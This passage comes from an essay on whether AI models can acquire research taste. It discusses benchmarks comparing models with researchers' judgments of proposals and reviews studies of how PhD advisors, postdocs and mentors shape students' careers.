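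The researchers in each comparison weren't equally reliable either. The 68% agreement comes from comparing confident researchers with others of any confidence level. If the others were right only 72% of the time, the confident ones would have to be right about 91% of the time to produce the same agreement. The perfect learner's score would then be above 80%.

The formula also assumes that one proposal in each pair is better, which is what a sceptic doubts. It can therefore show only that low agreement is compatible with a shared standard, not that the standard exists.

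### How the models did

Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models in the main test, matching the researchers' verdicts on 60% of pairs. If the benchmark's verdicts are right 87% of the time, Fable 5 picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. The 60% score has a margin of error of ten points either way, so the adjusted figure could plausibly be anywhere from chance to about 77%.

Much of the models' disagreement with the verdicts came from pairs of proposals written for the same question. Fable 5 matched only 31% of verdicts on these pairs, compared with 69% on pairs written for different questions. Models often preferred the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed to judge quality rather than how well each proposal answered the question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, Fable 5's score on the same-question pairs rose to 47%. With only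 18 such pairs, the exact figures mean little, but most of the other models showed the same pattern.

Scores also depended on how the task was worded. In the main test, models had to predict what a particular researcher would prefer. When Baig and colleagues instead asked for the model's own judgment, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. A benchmark this small can't reliably rank models whose scores change so much with the wording.

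Examples of the researchers' verdicts helped some models but not others. The examples were scores and comments on 30 of the questions, and Baig and colleagues tested the models on pairs from the rest. All models also saw the researchers' scoring guide. With the examples, Moonshot's Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54%, but Fable 5 went from 60% to 59% and Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%.

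One shortcut in the models' justifications was to describe a researcher as a cautious scorer who mostly gave 3s and disliked projects built on artificial data. Knowing such habits is a poor substitute for general research taste, but it is a reasonable start on the model's task, which was to predict this researcher.

### Ten minutes per proposal

Critics of TASTE argue that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, for a total of about ten minutes per proposal. Most models wrote no more than a few thousand words before answering, and each worked alone, while the researchers could learn from a partner. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, so more time may help at least some models.

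Baig and colleagues ran into the same problem when they compared longer proposals by people and by models. The researchers judging them preferred the model's proposal about half the time and agreed with one another about half the time. The comparison had no discussion stage, and Baig and colleagues concluded that it had needed one, along with more time.

If short reviews produce careless verdicts, TASTE understates how much taste researchers share. But the student's advisor needed only a minute, and supporters of taste often say that experts recognise quality quickly, so they can't easily argue that ten minutes is too short. They could answer that the advisor already knew the student's project and the literature around it, while the researchers in the study sometimes judged areas outside their expertise.

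An informal trial suggests that time isn't the whole explanation. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues had a model write 40 proposals, chose the two they liked best and entered them in a real meeting to select projects, alongside proposals by people. The researchers at the meeting, who didn't know that a model had written those two, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

### Competing with an advisor

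Political scientists disagree even about what kind of work their subject requires, so shared taste is hard to find in the field. Hall and Myers (2026) restricted their test in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* to studies of cause and effect in American politics. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, compares models with James Snyder, a prominent political economist who was one of Hall's advisors and later a frequent co-author.

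Hall and Myers gave summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, as examples of good taste, to 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Each model then tried 15 times to write a proposal that paired an important question with a convincing way to answer it, which produced more than 260 usable proposals. PhD candidates and language models compared these with condensed versions of Snyder's papers without knowing which were which. The graders judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach us more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer.

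Models released before 2026 almost always did worse than Snyder on design, and GPT-4 won only 9% of its comparisons. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although the two groups might differ in many other ways. The 2026 models, most of which beat Snyder, looked for natural experiments, in which an accident or a rule separates otherwise similar people or places. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its design comparisons, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

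The comparison probably favours the models somewhat. Snyder wrote many of the papers decades ago, and the graders may have judged them by newer standards. He also had to carry out his designs with data he could get, whereas a proposal can look excellent and fail when somebody tries to collect the data. Still, the improvement from older to newer models is too large to dismiss, since all of them were compared with the same published work.

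Choosing a question was much harder for the models. 杨 reports that only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder on this measure and that no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some of OpenAI's less capable models, despite its excellent designs.

SnyderBench gave models summaries of Snyder's papers, but its win rates don't show whether the summaries helped the models learn Snyder's taste. To test that, the same models would also have to write proposals without the summaries. The improvement over time is also more likely to come from the models' general ability than from the summaries, since older and newer models received the same kind of help.

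### Is a good question a relational good?

The human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Hall and Myers offer two explanations for the models' poor results. The models may still lack a sense of what makes political research important, or the quality of a question in such a field may not be a meaningful target. They suggest that a research question could be what the economist Alex Imas might call a relational good, something people value because a human made it, whatever its other merits. A handmade birthday card, for example, means more than an identical printed one. Hall and Myers say they don't yet know whether research questions are like this.

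If people value a question partly because Snyder asked it, no amount of training would let a model match Snyder. But this is unlikely to explain the results, because graders who don't know who wrote a proposal can't give it extra credit for having a human author. A weaker version of the idea could still be true. Snyder helped shape the field in which the graders trained, so they may have learned to find that kind of question important even without recognising the papers.

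Low agreement also doesn't show that the graders had no common standard. Suppose each grader independently preferred Snyder's question 60% of the time. Two graders would then agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of comparisons, which a small study couldn't distinguish from chance. Yet the models would lose 60% of the time. If the verdicts were noise, models should have won about half of their comparisons on question quality, but most did worse. The human graders may therefore have shared a preference too weak to show up in their agreement, though the language-model graders could also have produced this result.

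### Learning one advisor's taste

Supporters of transmission can reply that advisors don't need to agree, because a student learns from only one. If one advisor consistently dislikes surveys and another consistently likes them, a student of either could learn to predict what her own advisor will say, despite the disagreement.

It matters whether the disagreement is stable, because a student can learn a reviewer's lasting preferences but not passing moods or mistakes. The half of the variation that Cortes and Lawrence call subjective could come from lasting preferences, or from reviewers being tired or misunderstanding a proof. To tell these apart, the same person would have to judge the same work more than once without remembering the first verdict. The researchers in TASTE did score proposals twice, but the second time, they had just spent an hour discussing them.

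Stable preferences would also raise the limit on a learner's score. The formula treats a researcher's departures from the common standard as random errors. But a learner who knew that a particular researcher always marked down artificial data could predict some of these departures, and so match that researcher more often than a perfect judge of quality would.

A second reply is that discussion can bring researchers closer to agreement, though the evidence is mixed. Talking can correct a misreading or bring up an earlier paper, and the most confident researchers in TASTE agreed more afterwards. But the NeurIPS committees' scores barely converged, and agreement across all of TASTE's verdicts didn't rise. Some disagreement seems to remain even when people understand each other well.

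Neither reply fully answers the sceptic, because the student's taste must also improve by some standard other than her advisor's approval. Two advisors with different tastes could both bring about such improvement. One might teach students to measure carefully and another to take risks, and both groups of students might waste less time on projects from which no one can learn anything.

Different tastes can also be useful to a field. Cortes and Lawrence warn against removing the subjective part of reviewing, because if every committee made the same mistake, they would all reject the same kind of paper. A student whose advisor dislikes surveys can take her survey to another advisor. If both advisors relied on the same model for their judgment, the second would probably give her the same answer as the first.

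## Do advisors make their students better researchers, or do they pick better students?

Asking whether an AI system could learn taste the way students do assumes that students get it from their advisors. The best-known evidence is the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's finding, in *Scientific Elite* (1977), that many American Nobel laureates had trained under other laureates. Laureates also tend to come from the same few universities. *Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) notes that of ten Japanese winners of the physics prize, five took their doctorates at the University of Tokyo and four at Nagoya University.

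Good teaching would produce this pattern, but so would other things. The best applicants want to work with laureates, who can choose among them. A laureate's lab probably has more money and better equipment than most. A letter from a famous advisor can also get a student a job that an equally good student elsewhere would miss.

Selection alone can create a large gap between advisors' success rates. Suppose advisors teach nothing, and 20 of 100 new students will do well whoever trains them. A famous advisor has first choice and takes ten students, eight of whom are among the 20. This advisor's success rate is 80%, while the rate for everyone else is 12 out of 90, or about 13%.

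### Sorting in economics

In *Fast Track or Failure*, van Ours and Ridder found that economics PhD students at three Dutch universities were more likely to finish if their supervisor was a productive researcher. The reason seemed to be that productive supervisors attracted and selected better students. They found no evidence that having an active researcher as a supervisor made any difference by itself.

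In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) studied about 8,000 graduates of eight elite American universities. They counted each graduate's papers in 137 widely cited journals over the six years after the PhD. Students published more if their advisors published more. Of the three measures of an advisor's record they compared, the best predictor was how much the advisor's earlier students had published. One extra paper per earlier student was associated with 0.43 extra papers by the current student.

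To find out how much of this was sorting, Angrist and Diederichs compared whole cohorts from the same school. Suppose the best students at Princeton choose the most productive advisors, who teach them nothing. Those advisors will look good, but the average for all Princeton students will be the same as if the students had spread out evenly among advisors. If productive advisors do help their students, the average should rise when the school has more of them.

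Most of the associations weakened in this test. The effect of an advisor's record with earlier students was smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Schools that hired an advisor with an outstanding record of this kind showed little sign of improvement in their graduates' research. Only the association with advisors' own research held up. One more paper per advisor over five years was associated with about 0.16 more papers per student, which is at least as large as the association among individual students.

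Comparing cohorts removes sorting within a school but not between schools. A department that hires prolific researchers may also start to attract stronger applicants, which would raise its students' average success even if the teaching didn't improve. Even the fullest models, which included the advisors' records and the students' own early publications, explained at most 14% of the variation in students' success.

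### The dismissals of 1933

A cleaner test would use professors who left for reasons unrelated to their students. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, found such a case in Nazi Germany. The government used a law of April 1933 to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service. In 1933 and 1934, German universities lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Those who left were younger on average than those who stayed, and they had written nearly half of the field's recent work, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin lost 5 of its 13, while Munich and Hamburg lost none.

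Waldinger used data on 690 people who received mathematics PhDs from German universities between 1923 and 1938. The study compared how students' results changed in departments that lost eminent professors with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between departments and of changes that affected every German student, such as the new regime's university policies. Waldinger measured a department's quality by the average number of citations per professor.

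| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of a faculty one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations over a lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and some lasted for decades. Having fewer professors doesn't fully explain them. Waldinger was helped in separating the effect of professor quality from that of the number of students per professor by the fact that some departments lost people who were less cited than their colleagues, which raised the department's average quality as it shrank. Kiel, for instance, lost two of its five mathematicians, and the average quality of its mathematicians rose.

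However, the study measures the effect of a good department, because students at Göttingen lost supervisors at the same time as the lectures, seminars and informal conversations changed. Selection could also explain part of the effect. Outstanding students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates, and the average student changed university about once. If the best students avoided Göttingen after 1933, its later graduates would have done worse partly because they were already weaker. Waldinger did check one change in the student body, and found that leaving out Jewish students made no difference to the results.

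Lack of resources is an unlikely explanation, since mathematicians need little equipment. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of the local faculty had no effect on professors' productivity. If the dismissals had hurt students mainly by ruining departments as places to work, the professors who remained should have suffered too. Waldinger suggests that young researchers depend more on the people around them because they don't yet have a professional network outside their university. That could mean good professors teach their students more, or that they mostly provide contacts.

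### Exchanging one advisor for another

Giving a student a new advisor and changing nothing else would isolate the advisor's effect. Kikuchi and Nakajima found something close to this in physics at the University of Tokyo, where students take a two-year master's degree and then a doctorate, usually under the same advisor. If the advisor retired, moved or died in between, the students normally stayed and continued under someone else. The study covers 1,484 students and 119 advisors, with doctorates from 1970 to 2004.

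A replacement could be better or worse than the original advisor, so there was no reason to expect students to gain or lose on average. But if advisors differ in quality, some students should gain and others should lose, and results should become more spread out. Kikuchi and Nakajima measured this spread. They took the change in students' research output from the master's to the doctorate, and compared it between two cohorts that had started under the same advisor. Call the difference between the cohorts D. If the advisor stayed for both, D is only noise. If the advisor left during one of them, D also contains the gap in quality between the new advisor and the old. The average of D² is therefore larger after a departure, by

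β = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

where σ² is the variance of advisor quality and ρ is the correlation between the quality of the old and new advisors. Nobody knows ρ, but a correlation can't be lower than −1, so β can't be more than 4σ². The variance of advisor quality must then be at least β/4.

The more cautious of Kikuchi and Nakajima's main estimates is that an advisor one standard deviation better raised a student's doctoral output by at least 0.54 standard deviations. When they counted only first-author papers in top journals, the gain was 0.64 papers, compared with an average of 0.39 per student. For comparison, they cite two studies of undergraduate teaching in which a professor one standard deviation better raised grades by about 0.05 standard deviations.

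Selection does not easily explain this result, because the method compares each student's doctoral work with the same student's earlier work. Some students might have known that a professor was about to retire and chosen accordingly, but the effect remained when Kikuchi and Nakajima counted only moves, deaths and other departures before retirement age. It was smaller but still present when they did not count papers that students wrote with their advisors. Departures of other professors in the same research area had little or no detectable effect on students, so the influence seems to come more from the student's own advisor than from the department.

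The method infers differences in advisor quality from how much students' results vary. Its weakness is that losing an advisor could make results more varied even if all advisors were equally good, because it could set back one student in the middle of an experiment and free another from an unpromising project. Kikuchi and Nakajima found no significant average effect of a change of advisor, which is evidence against disruption that harms everyone, but not against disruption that harms some students and helps others. They also left out students who took more than six years to finish or never finished, and these students may have suffered most.

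A better advisor may also help without teaching anything. *Superstar Extinction* found that after star scientists died, their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by a lasting 5% to 8%. These collaborators were coauthors and not necessarily students, but losing someone who contributes ideas and work to your papers lowers your output even if they weren't teaching you.

### Does the advisor's attention matter?

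If advisors teach, students who get more of an advisor's time should learn more. Nobody has good records of how advisors spend their time, so researchers use substitutes, such as the advisor's career stage or the size of the advisor's group.

*The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom, to study 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. The paper measured success by the number of students each went on to train. This is an odd measure, but it was closely related to publications, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences had trained many more students than other mathematicians. To work out what to expect by chance, the paper shuffled the links between advisors and students 1,000 times, keeping everyone's graduation year and number of students the same.

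When an advisor trained ten or more students, those from the first third of the advisor's career went on to train 29% more students of their own than expected, while those from the last third trained 31% fewer. Students whose advisors trained only one or two people went on to train 37% more than expected.

One explanation for this is that advisors spend less time on each student as their careers go on. Fame is a poor explanation, because the early students arrived before their advisor was well known. Malmgren and colleagues point out that selection could also produce the pattern. Students who hope to train many people themselves may look for a rising advisor, while less ambitious students go to an established one. An advisor's subject may also have gone out of fashion by the end of a long career, so that the last students had trouble attracting students of their own.

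*Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026) found a similar advantage for younger advisors in a much larger and more recent sample, 250,838 pairs of American advisors and students who graduated between 2006 and 2019. Students of early-career advisors published more, received more citations, and had 27.5% higher odds of getting a faculty job in the United States within five years than students of late-career advisors. In most fields, however, students of late-career advisors were more likely to later work independently with their advisor's collaborators, so senior advisors do seem to pass on contacts. These are all associations, and the study has nothing like the German dismissals to rule out selection.

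In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) studied group size using data on 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. For each scientist, they counted how many people the same mentor had trained within five years before or after, and compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest quarter. They counted a scientist as having survived in academia if that scientist trained at least one person within 25 years.

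Among those who trained in the 1990s, the survival rate was 30% to 40% lower for people from big groups than for people from small ones. But the survivors from big groups received more citations per year and trained more people. Big groups may offer better training to those who can stand it, but selection could also explain the difference. Suppose two groups each take ten students with the same range of ability, and five survive in the small group but only three in the big one. If the ablest survive in both, the three will be better on average than the five, even if nobody in the big group learned more.

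Xing and colleagues tried to account for differences between the groups by matching people on their mentor's publications, their own early record and similar measures, and the gap in survival remained. But matching balances only what the database records, which doesn't include talent or ambition. It can also remove part of the advisor's effect, because a student's papers from the first five years may already reflect good advising.

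Xing and colleagues' most direct evidence about attention comes from papers that mentors and students wrote together. In big groups, the students who stayed had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who dropped out. In small groups there was no noticeable difference. Xing and colleagues suggest that a mentor's attention protects students from dropping out when it is scarce. But the data would look the same if busy mentors picked out the students who already seemed most promising and worked mainly with them.

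In economics, an advisor's workload seems to matter less. Angrist and Diederichs found that students of advisors with many other students did no worse, and that graduates of large and small cohorts published about equally well. Writing papers with an advisor also made no difference to a student's later success. This difference between fields may arise because doctoral students in economics depend less on a shared laboratory, but the results for chemistry and physics still don't apply to every field.

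### Better results without better judgment

These studies all count papers, citations, jobs or later students, and none tests whether a student can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Kikuchi and Nakajima list a taste for "good" physics among the things students learn in Japanese laboratories, along with reading papers and choosing topics, but they measure only publications, up to about four years after the doctorate.

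This matters because an advisor can improve a student's record by using his taste on her behalf. Suppose the Portuguese experiment works and the student publishes it in a good journal. Any study that counts papers would credit her advisor with a success. But he chose the experiment, and she could repeat this three or four times, graduate with an excellent record and still not know how to choose her next problem.

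Waldinger's long-term results are better evidence on this point, since someone who becomes a full professor has usually spent years choosing problems without an advisor. But an early advantage can last without any difference in judgment. Publishing a dissertation in a top journal helps a mathematician get a good first job, which provides the time and colleagues to write the next papers.

One outcome that Hong and colleagues report, how disruptive students' work was, may be closer to taste. Disruption is usually measured by whether later papers cite a work without also citing the earlier work it built on. Students of late-career advisors scored slightly higher, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for how disruptive the advisor's own work was. The students may have learned to look for disruptive problems, or they may have inherited their advisor's topics. Adventurous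 students may also choose adventurous advisors.

Selection is strong enough to explain much of the apparent advantage of having a distinguished advisor, but it is hard to see how it could explain everything that happened to students in Germany and Tokyo. The people who train a researcher do make a difference, but these studies can't separate an advisor's teaching from the other help an advisor provides, especially good contacts and well-chosen problems.

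Whether an advisor helps by teaching or in other ways may not matter much for a student's career, because a good problem or a timely introduction is as useful as a lesson. But it matters a great deal for an AI system. A letter of recommendation wouldn't help a model, and if the advisor's main contribution was choosing the problems, he would have to keep choosing them for the model.

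## What students take from their advisors

By graduation, a student may have picked up her advisor's subject, code, contacts and dislike of surveys, along with a knack for getting papers accepted. Any of these could help her career, but only some involve taste. To find out what students take from their advisors, researchers have compared the students of similar advisors and traced how far students moved away from their advisors' work. One group graded what students wrote on their own.

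### Students of future prizewinners

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, looked for an ability in advisors that nobody could see when students chose them. They followed 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched advisors who later won a scientific prize with others who looked the same on 11 measures, including field, year of first paper, citations, topics, number of students and university rank. For measures that change over time, such as citations, they matched the advisors year by year from their first papers until the prize.

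They then compared the two groups of students, including a future winner's students only if they graduated before the prize. If students choose advisors by reputation, the two groups should have been about equally talented. Any later difference between the groups would then come from something about the future winners that their records didn't show.

The students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. The ratios were almost the same for students who graduated at least ten years before their advisor's prize. After Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as the student's own citations and whether the advisor belonged to the Academy, the odds of a prize were 2.1 times as high and the odds of entering the Academy 1.4 times as high. Adjusting for the student's citations may understate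 the advisor's effect, since a good advisor could have raised them. Uzzi told Chemistry World that having such a mentor "doubled or quadrupled" a researcher's chance of a superstar career, but the adjusted figure for that outcome is 1.5.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the future winners passed on tacit knowledge about how to choose problems, frame questions, answer reviewers and present results. Like Collins, Uzzi thinks this knowledge passes best face to face, according to Kellogg Insight. But the data don't measure tacit knowledge. The term refers to whatever remains unexplained after the matching, and the researchers call for future work to measure it directly.

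Several other differences could remain after the matching, including the advisor's standing. Academy membership wasn't among the 11 matched measures, and having an advisor in the Academy raised a student's odds of entering it by a factor of 2.1, more than having a future prizewinner as an advisor did. Existing members elect new ones, so this may have more to do with students' connections than with what they learned.

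The timing of the students' success is also ambiguous. For about ten years after graduation, the students of future prizewinners averaged 28 citations a year, against 37 for the other group. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that their comparison is conservative, because early leads usually grow. Perhaps these students had learned to choose problems that take longer to produce results, which would be a matter of taste. But the same pattern would appear if their subject became fashionable late, bringing the advisor a prize and the students some recognition.

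Students may even have contributed to their advisors' success, since an exceptional student's thesis can become the work for which the advisor wins the prize. Counting only students who graduated long before the prize doesn't rule this out, because committees often award prizes for work that is decades old.

An AI version of this study would avoid some of these problems. A laboratory could have several researchers with similar records each teach a copy of the same model, then compare the copies' judgments. The copies wouldn't have chosen their teachers, and a prize committee's familiarity with them couldn't affect the results.

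### Leaving the advisor's topics

Ma and colleagues also found that students did better when they worked on different topics from their advisors. Students who wrote a larger share of their papers with their advisors were less likely to win a prize or enter the Academy. If students mainly inherited a promising subject, those who stayed with it should have done best.

The finding about shared papers is weaker than it looks, because successful students go on to write more papers without their advisor, which lowers the share they wrote together. Suppose two students each write five papers with their advisor. One writes one more paper and leaves research, so her advisor co-wrote 83% of her papers. The other writes 100 papers in total, so her advisor co-wrote 5%. The second would look more independent even if the two had behaved identically as students.

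*Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (Zeng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) covers 239,931 pairs of mentors and students in the biosciences. It measures the share of papers each student wrote with their mentor, up to the third year after graduation, and how often the student published in a fixed set of highly cited journals. Students with a larger share tended to publish more in these journals during training, but less afterwards. We would expect this pattern if some advisors choose good problems for their students without teaching them to choose, but also if weaker students rely more on their advisors.

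Leaving the advisor's topics early doesn't seem to help, though. Zeng and colleagues measured how many topics students kept during the first three years after the training period, and found that those who kept more later published more in the highly cited journals. Over longer periods, keeping the same topics became less favourable.

Students also seem to do less well if they move too far from their advisor's work. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, studied half a million mentoring records in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They linked two papers if some other paper cited both, then measured how many links separated each student's papers from the mentor's. In all three fields, students at a moderate distance from their mentors had the most citations over their careers, and those who stayed very close or went very far had fewer. The pattern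 held when the researchers measured distance by comparing the papers' meaning instead.

The most successful students often started in one of their mentor's side interests and later added subjects of their own. In chemistry, about 3% of students earned more citations than their mentor on the mentor's main topics, while about 39% did so on the side topics. Part of that gap is expected because mentors have written more about their main topics and are harder to beat there. The analysis of who did best also covers only people with careers of at least 30 years, so it leaves out students who worked independently and had to leave research. The study therefore probably makes independence look safer than it is.

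The equivalent for an AI system would be to learn from a researcher's decisions in one subject and then work in a neighbouring one. If it also made good choices there, it would have learned more than which topics the researcher favours.

### Learning from two people

A student with two teachers can't copy both when they disagree. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who had trained under one mentor for the PhD and another as a postdoc (a researcher working in someone else's laboratory after finishing a PhD). The dataset contained 18,856 sets of a trainee and two mentors, but only 2,109 had enough information for the final model.

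Liénard and colleagues turned the abstracts of each person's papers into a list of 400 numbers representing their content. When comparing two people, they left out any papers the two had written together. If two people's lists point in nearly the same direction, their work is similar. Trainees were more likely to stay in research if their two mentors' work was dissimilar and their own work was close to both. The researchers conclude that successful trainees combine what they learn from different people.

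The evidence for combination is less complete than this suggests. Liénard and colleagues dropped similarity to the PhD mentor from their final model because it did not improve predictions, and kept similarity to the postdoctoral mentor. The mentors' records of training people also predicted success better than any measure of the papers' content. Liénard and colleagues point out that two mentors from different fields bring two sets of contacts, which gives a trainee more places to look for a job. They also counted trainees as having stayed in research only if they went on to train someone, which is weak evidence of the quality of the trainees' ideas.

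Combining teachers is also risky. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. They found that students with several supervisors trained more students of their own than those with one. But when the supervisors came from different specialities, their students were more likely to train either many students or none.

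Researchers with several mentors don't learn research from all of them. *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success* (Setiono, Ho and Lambert, 2026) surveyed the mentoring of researchers with early-career awards from the US National Institutes of Health. Research mentors mostly helped with publications and grants, while help with careers and morale more often came from other people, such as coaches and sponsors. A model doesn't need a sponsor, so it wouldn't get some of the advantages of having several mentors.

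AI systems, like students, might benefit from learning from two researchers with different tastes. Averaging the researchers' judgments would hide their disagreements, so the model would do better to learn from each one's critiques separately and then work out which objections apply to a new proposal. Some of the resulting models would probably be worse than a model with one teacher, but a laboratory can train several and keep the best, which would be cruel to do with PhD students.

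### Who does the teaching in a laboratory

A student sees her advisor for perhaps an hour a week. She may spend the rest of the week a few desks away from a postdoc who has already made most of the mistakes she will make.

In *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019) measured students' research skills, which the studies of careers don't. They recruited 336 students who started biology PhDs at 53 American universities in 2014. Each year for four years, they asked the students for a piece of research writing they had written alone, such as a draft paper or a dissertation proposal. Two raters, who didn't know whose work it was, scored it on 12 skills, including forming testable hypotheses, designing experiments, using proper controls, basing conclusions on results and noticing alternative explanations. The scores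 come close to measuring two parts of taste, designing experiments and interpreting them, but they leave out whether the problem was worth choosing.

Only about 35% of the students improved steadily over the four years. Another 13% got worse and then recovered, and about half stayed flat or declined. Time in a laboratory evidently isn't enough by itself to produce these skills, at least in writing.

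In the students' second year, Feldon and colleagues also asked them who took part in various laboratory activities. Students whose postdocs took part in laboratory discussions had 4.2 times the odds of improving steadily (95% interval 1.6 to 11.1). Merely having postdocs in the laboratory made no detectable difference. Neither did the activities of the principal investigator, who runs the laboratory and is usually the advisor, nor the quality of the student's relations with faculty.

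Feldon and colleagues describe an odds ratio like this as "over 4 times as likely" to improve, but odds ratios overstate the difference in probability when an outcome is common. If 25% of students without active postdocs improved, their odds would be 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 4.2 gives 1.4 to 1, or a 58% chance, which is a little more than twice 25%.

The result is also uncertain for other reasons. Feldon and colleagues tested 78 possible predictors, though they corrected for this, and more than half of the skill scores were missing by the fourth year. They found that postdocs had an even larger effect on whether students moved up or stayed at the top between the third and fourth years, but only about 7% of students did either. The study doesn't show that advisors are useless. If nearly all principal investigators join in discussions, their students will differ little in this respect,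 and no statistical method could detect the effect. Principal investigators also hire the postdocs and decide whether people in the laboratory argue about each other's experiments.

In interviews with 82 of the students, 18 described hands-on instruction from postdocs and 17 described postdocs' feedback on their own work. This fits the idea that students learn through shared work better than the idea that they learn from a great master. The Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov because he spent a week with them while they hung the crystals, and postdocs are with students for years.

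An AI system would need something similar, such as comments on its ongoing experiments from several people who know the project. More experienced models might provide some of the comments. The forum that Wen and colleagues gave their agents is partly similar, but the agents were copies of one model, so none started with more experience than the others.

### Publishing in *Nature*

Students learn, among other things, how to get a paper into a particular journal. Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018), in *The Chaperone Effect in Scientific Publishing*, examined 6.1 million papers in 386 journals, assuming that the last author on each paper was its senior author. They classed senior authors as "new" if they had never published in that journal before, and as "chaperoned" if they had published there only in a junior position, usually under somebody more senior.

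The measure of the effect is

C = c / c_random

where c is the number of chaperoned senior authors divided by the number of new ones, and c_random is the same ratio after shuffling the order of names on every paper. A value above 1 means that senior authors had served as junior ones in that journal more often than chance would produce. The average was 0.73 in mathematics, 1.01 in chemistry, 1.21 in medicine and 1.41 in biology. It was highest, at 1.68, in the general journals *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. The low figure for mathematics is partly a matter of convention, because mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically.

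Sekara and colleagues found that scientists who had published one paper in *Nature* as a junior author had about a 10% chance of later publishing there as a senior author, and those with four had nearly a 20% chance. In the specialist journal *Physical Review D*, the chance was about 25% regardless of the number of junior papers. The researchers think junior authors learn unwritten skills from the senior author, such as how to pitch a result to a broad audience, write the cover letter and deal with editors. They acknowledge that they don't account for good students finding good mentors. Scientists with four junior papers in *Nature* were also probably doing well already.

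Papers by new senior authors in *Nature* received only about half as many citations as the others. If editors favoured names they know, which is another possible explanation, newcomers would need better papers to get in, and those papers should be cited more. The result is some evidence that experienced authors choose or present their work better, but they may also be cited more because they are better known.

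Of the things a student might take from an advisor, knowing how to get papers published is probably the easiest to give to a model. Much of it is what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could write down but rarely publish. A laboratory could give a model its rejected drafts, cover letters, referees' reports and replies. The model might then become very good at getting papers into *Nature*, a skill that overlaps with research taste but isn't the same.

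### Should a model agree with its advisor?

Successful students tend to move away from their advisors' topics, but they may keep their advisors' standards. Suppose the student spends her later career studying how hospitals use software, a subject her advisor knows nothing about, but still begins every project by asking what anyone would do differently afterwards. Ma and colleagues' measure would count her as having moved away from her advisor, even though she kept his taste.

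This makes agreement with an advisor's verdicts a doubtful training target. Students mostly bring an advisor proposals close to his own work, so a model rewarded for predicting his verdicts could do well by learning which topics he likes. That is the part of his taste that successful students tend to leave behind. Rewarding disagreement would be no better, because a model can disagree with a good advisor by being wrong.

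An advisor might not be the best judge of whether a student has learned his standards or only picked up his enthusiasms. Ma and colleagues cite a 1981 study of 62 highly productive mentors, who overwhelmingly said their most successful students were those whose careers were essentially identical to their own. If such a mentor graded two AI models, he might well prefer one that shared his enthusiasms to one that had learned his standards well enough to reject his favourite project.

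## Can a model learn from records of supervision?

An advisor who wanted to teach a model might already have years of supervision traces, which are records of guidance during research, such as meeting notes or comments on a draft. Unlike citations and journal decisions, which show how finished work fared, supervision traces date from when a project was still under way and can include ideas that never became papers, though each kind of record is incomplete.

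| Supervision trace | What it contains | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Decisions and next steps, sometimes with the options turned down | Most of the conversation, including the reasons |
| Comments on drafts | Objections to particular passages | Anything settled before there was a draft |
| Revision histories of text or code | Every saved change, in order | Who wanted the change, and why |
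| Laboratory notebooks | Failed experiments as well as successful ones | Experiments that the advisor ruled out |
| Logs of people steering AI agents | What the agent did, what the person told it and what happened next | What the person noticed but didn't type |

The notes from the student's meeting might read "start Portuguese, drop other two". They wouldn't include the advisor's objection to the doubt training, because he never voiced it. If the student had run that experiment anyway, her notebook would show the result, and his comments on her draft might explain what was wrong with the design. A laboratory would therefore get the most from its records by linking them, so that a line in the notes is connected to the code change it prompted and to the result of that change.

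### Copying and being corrected

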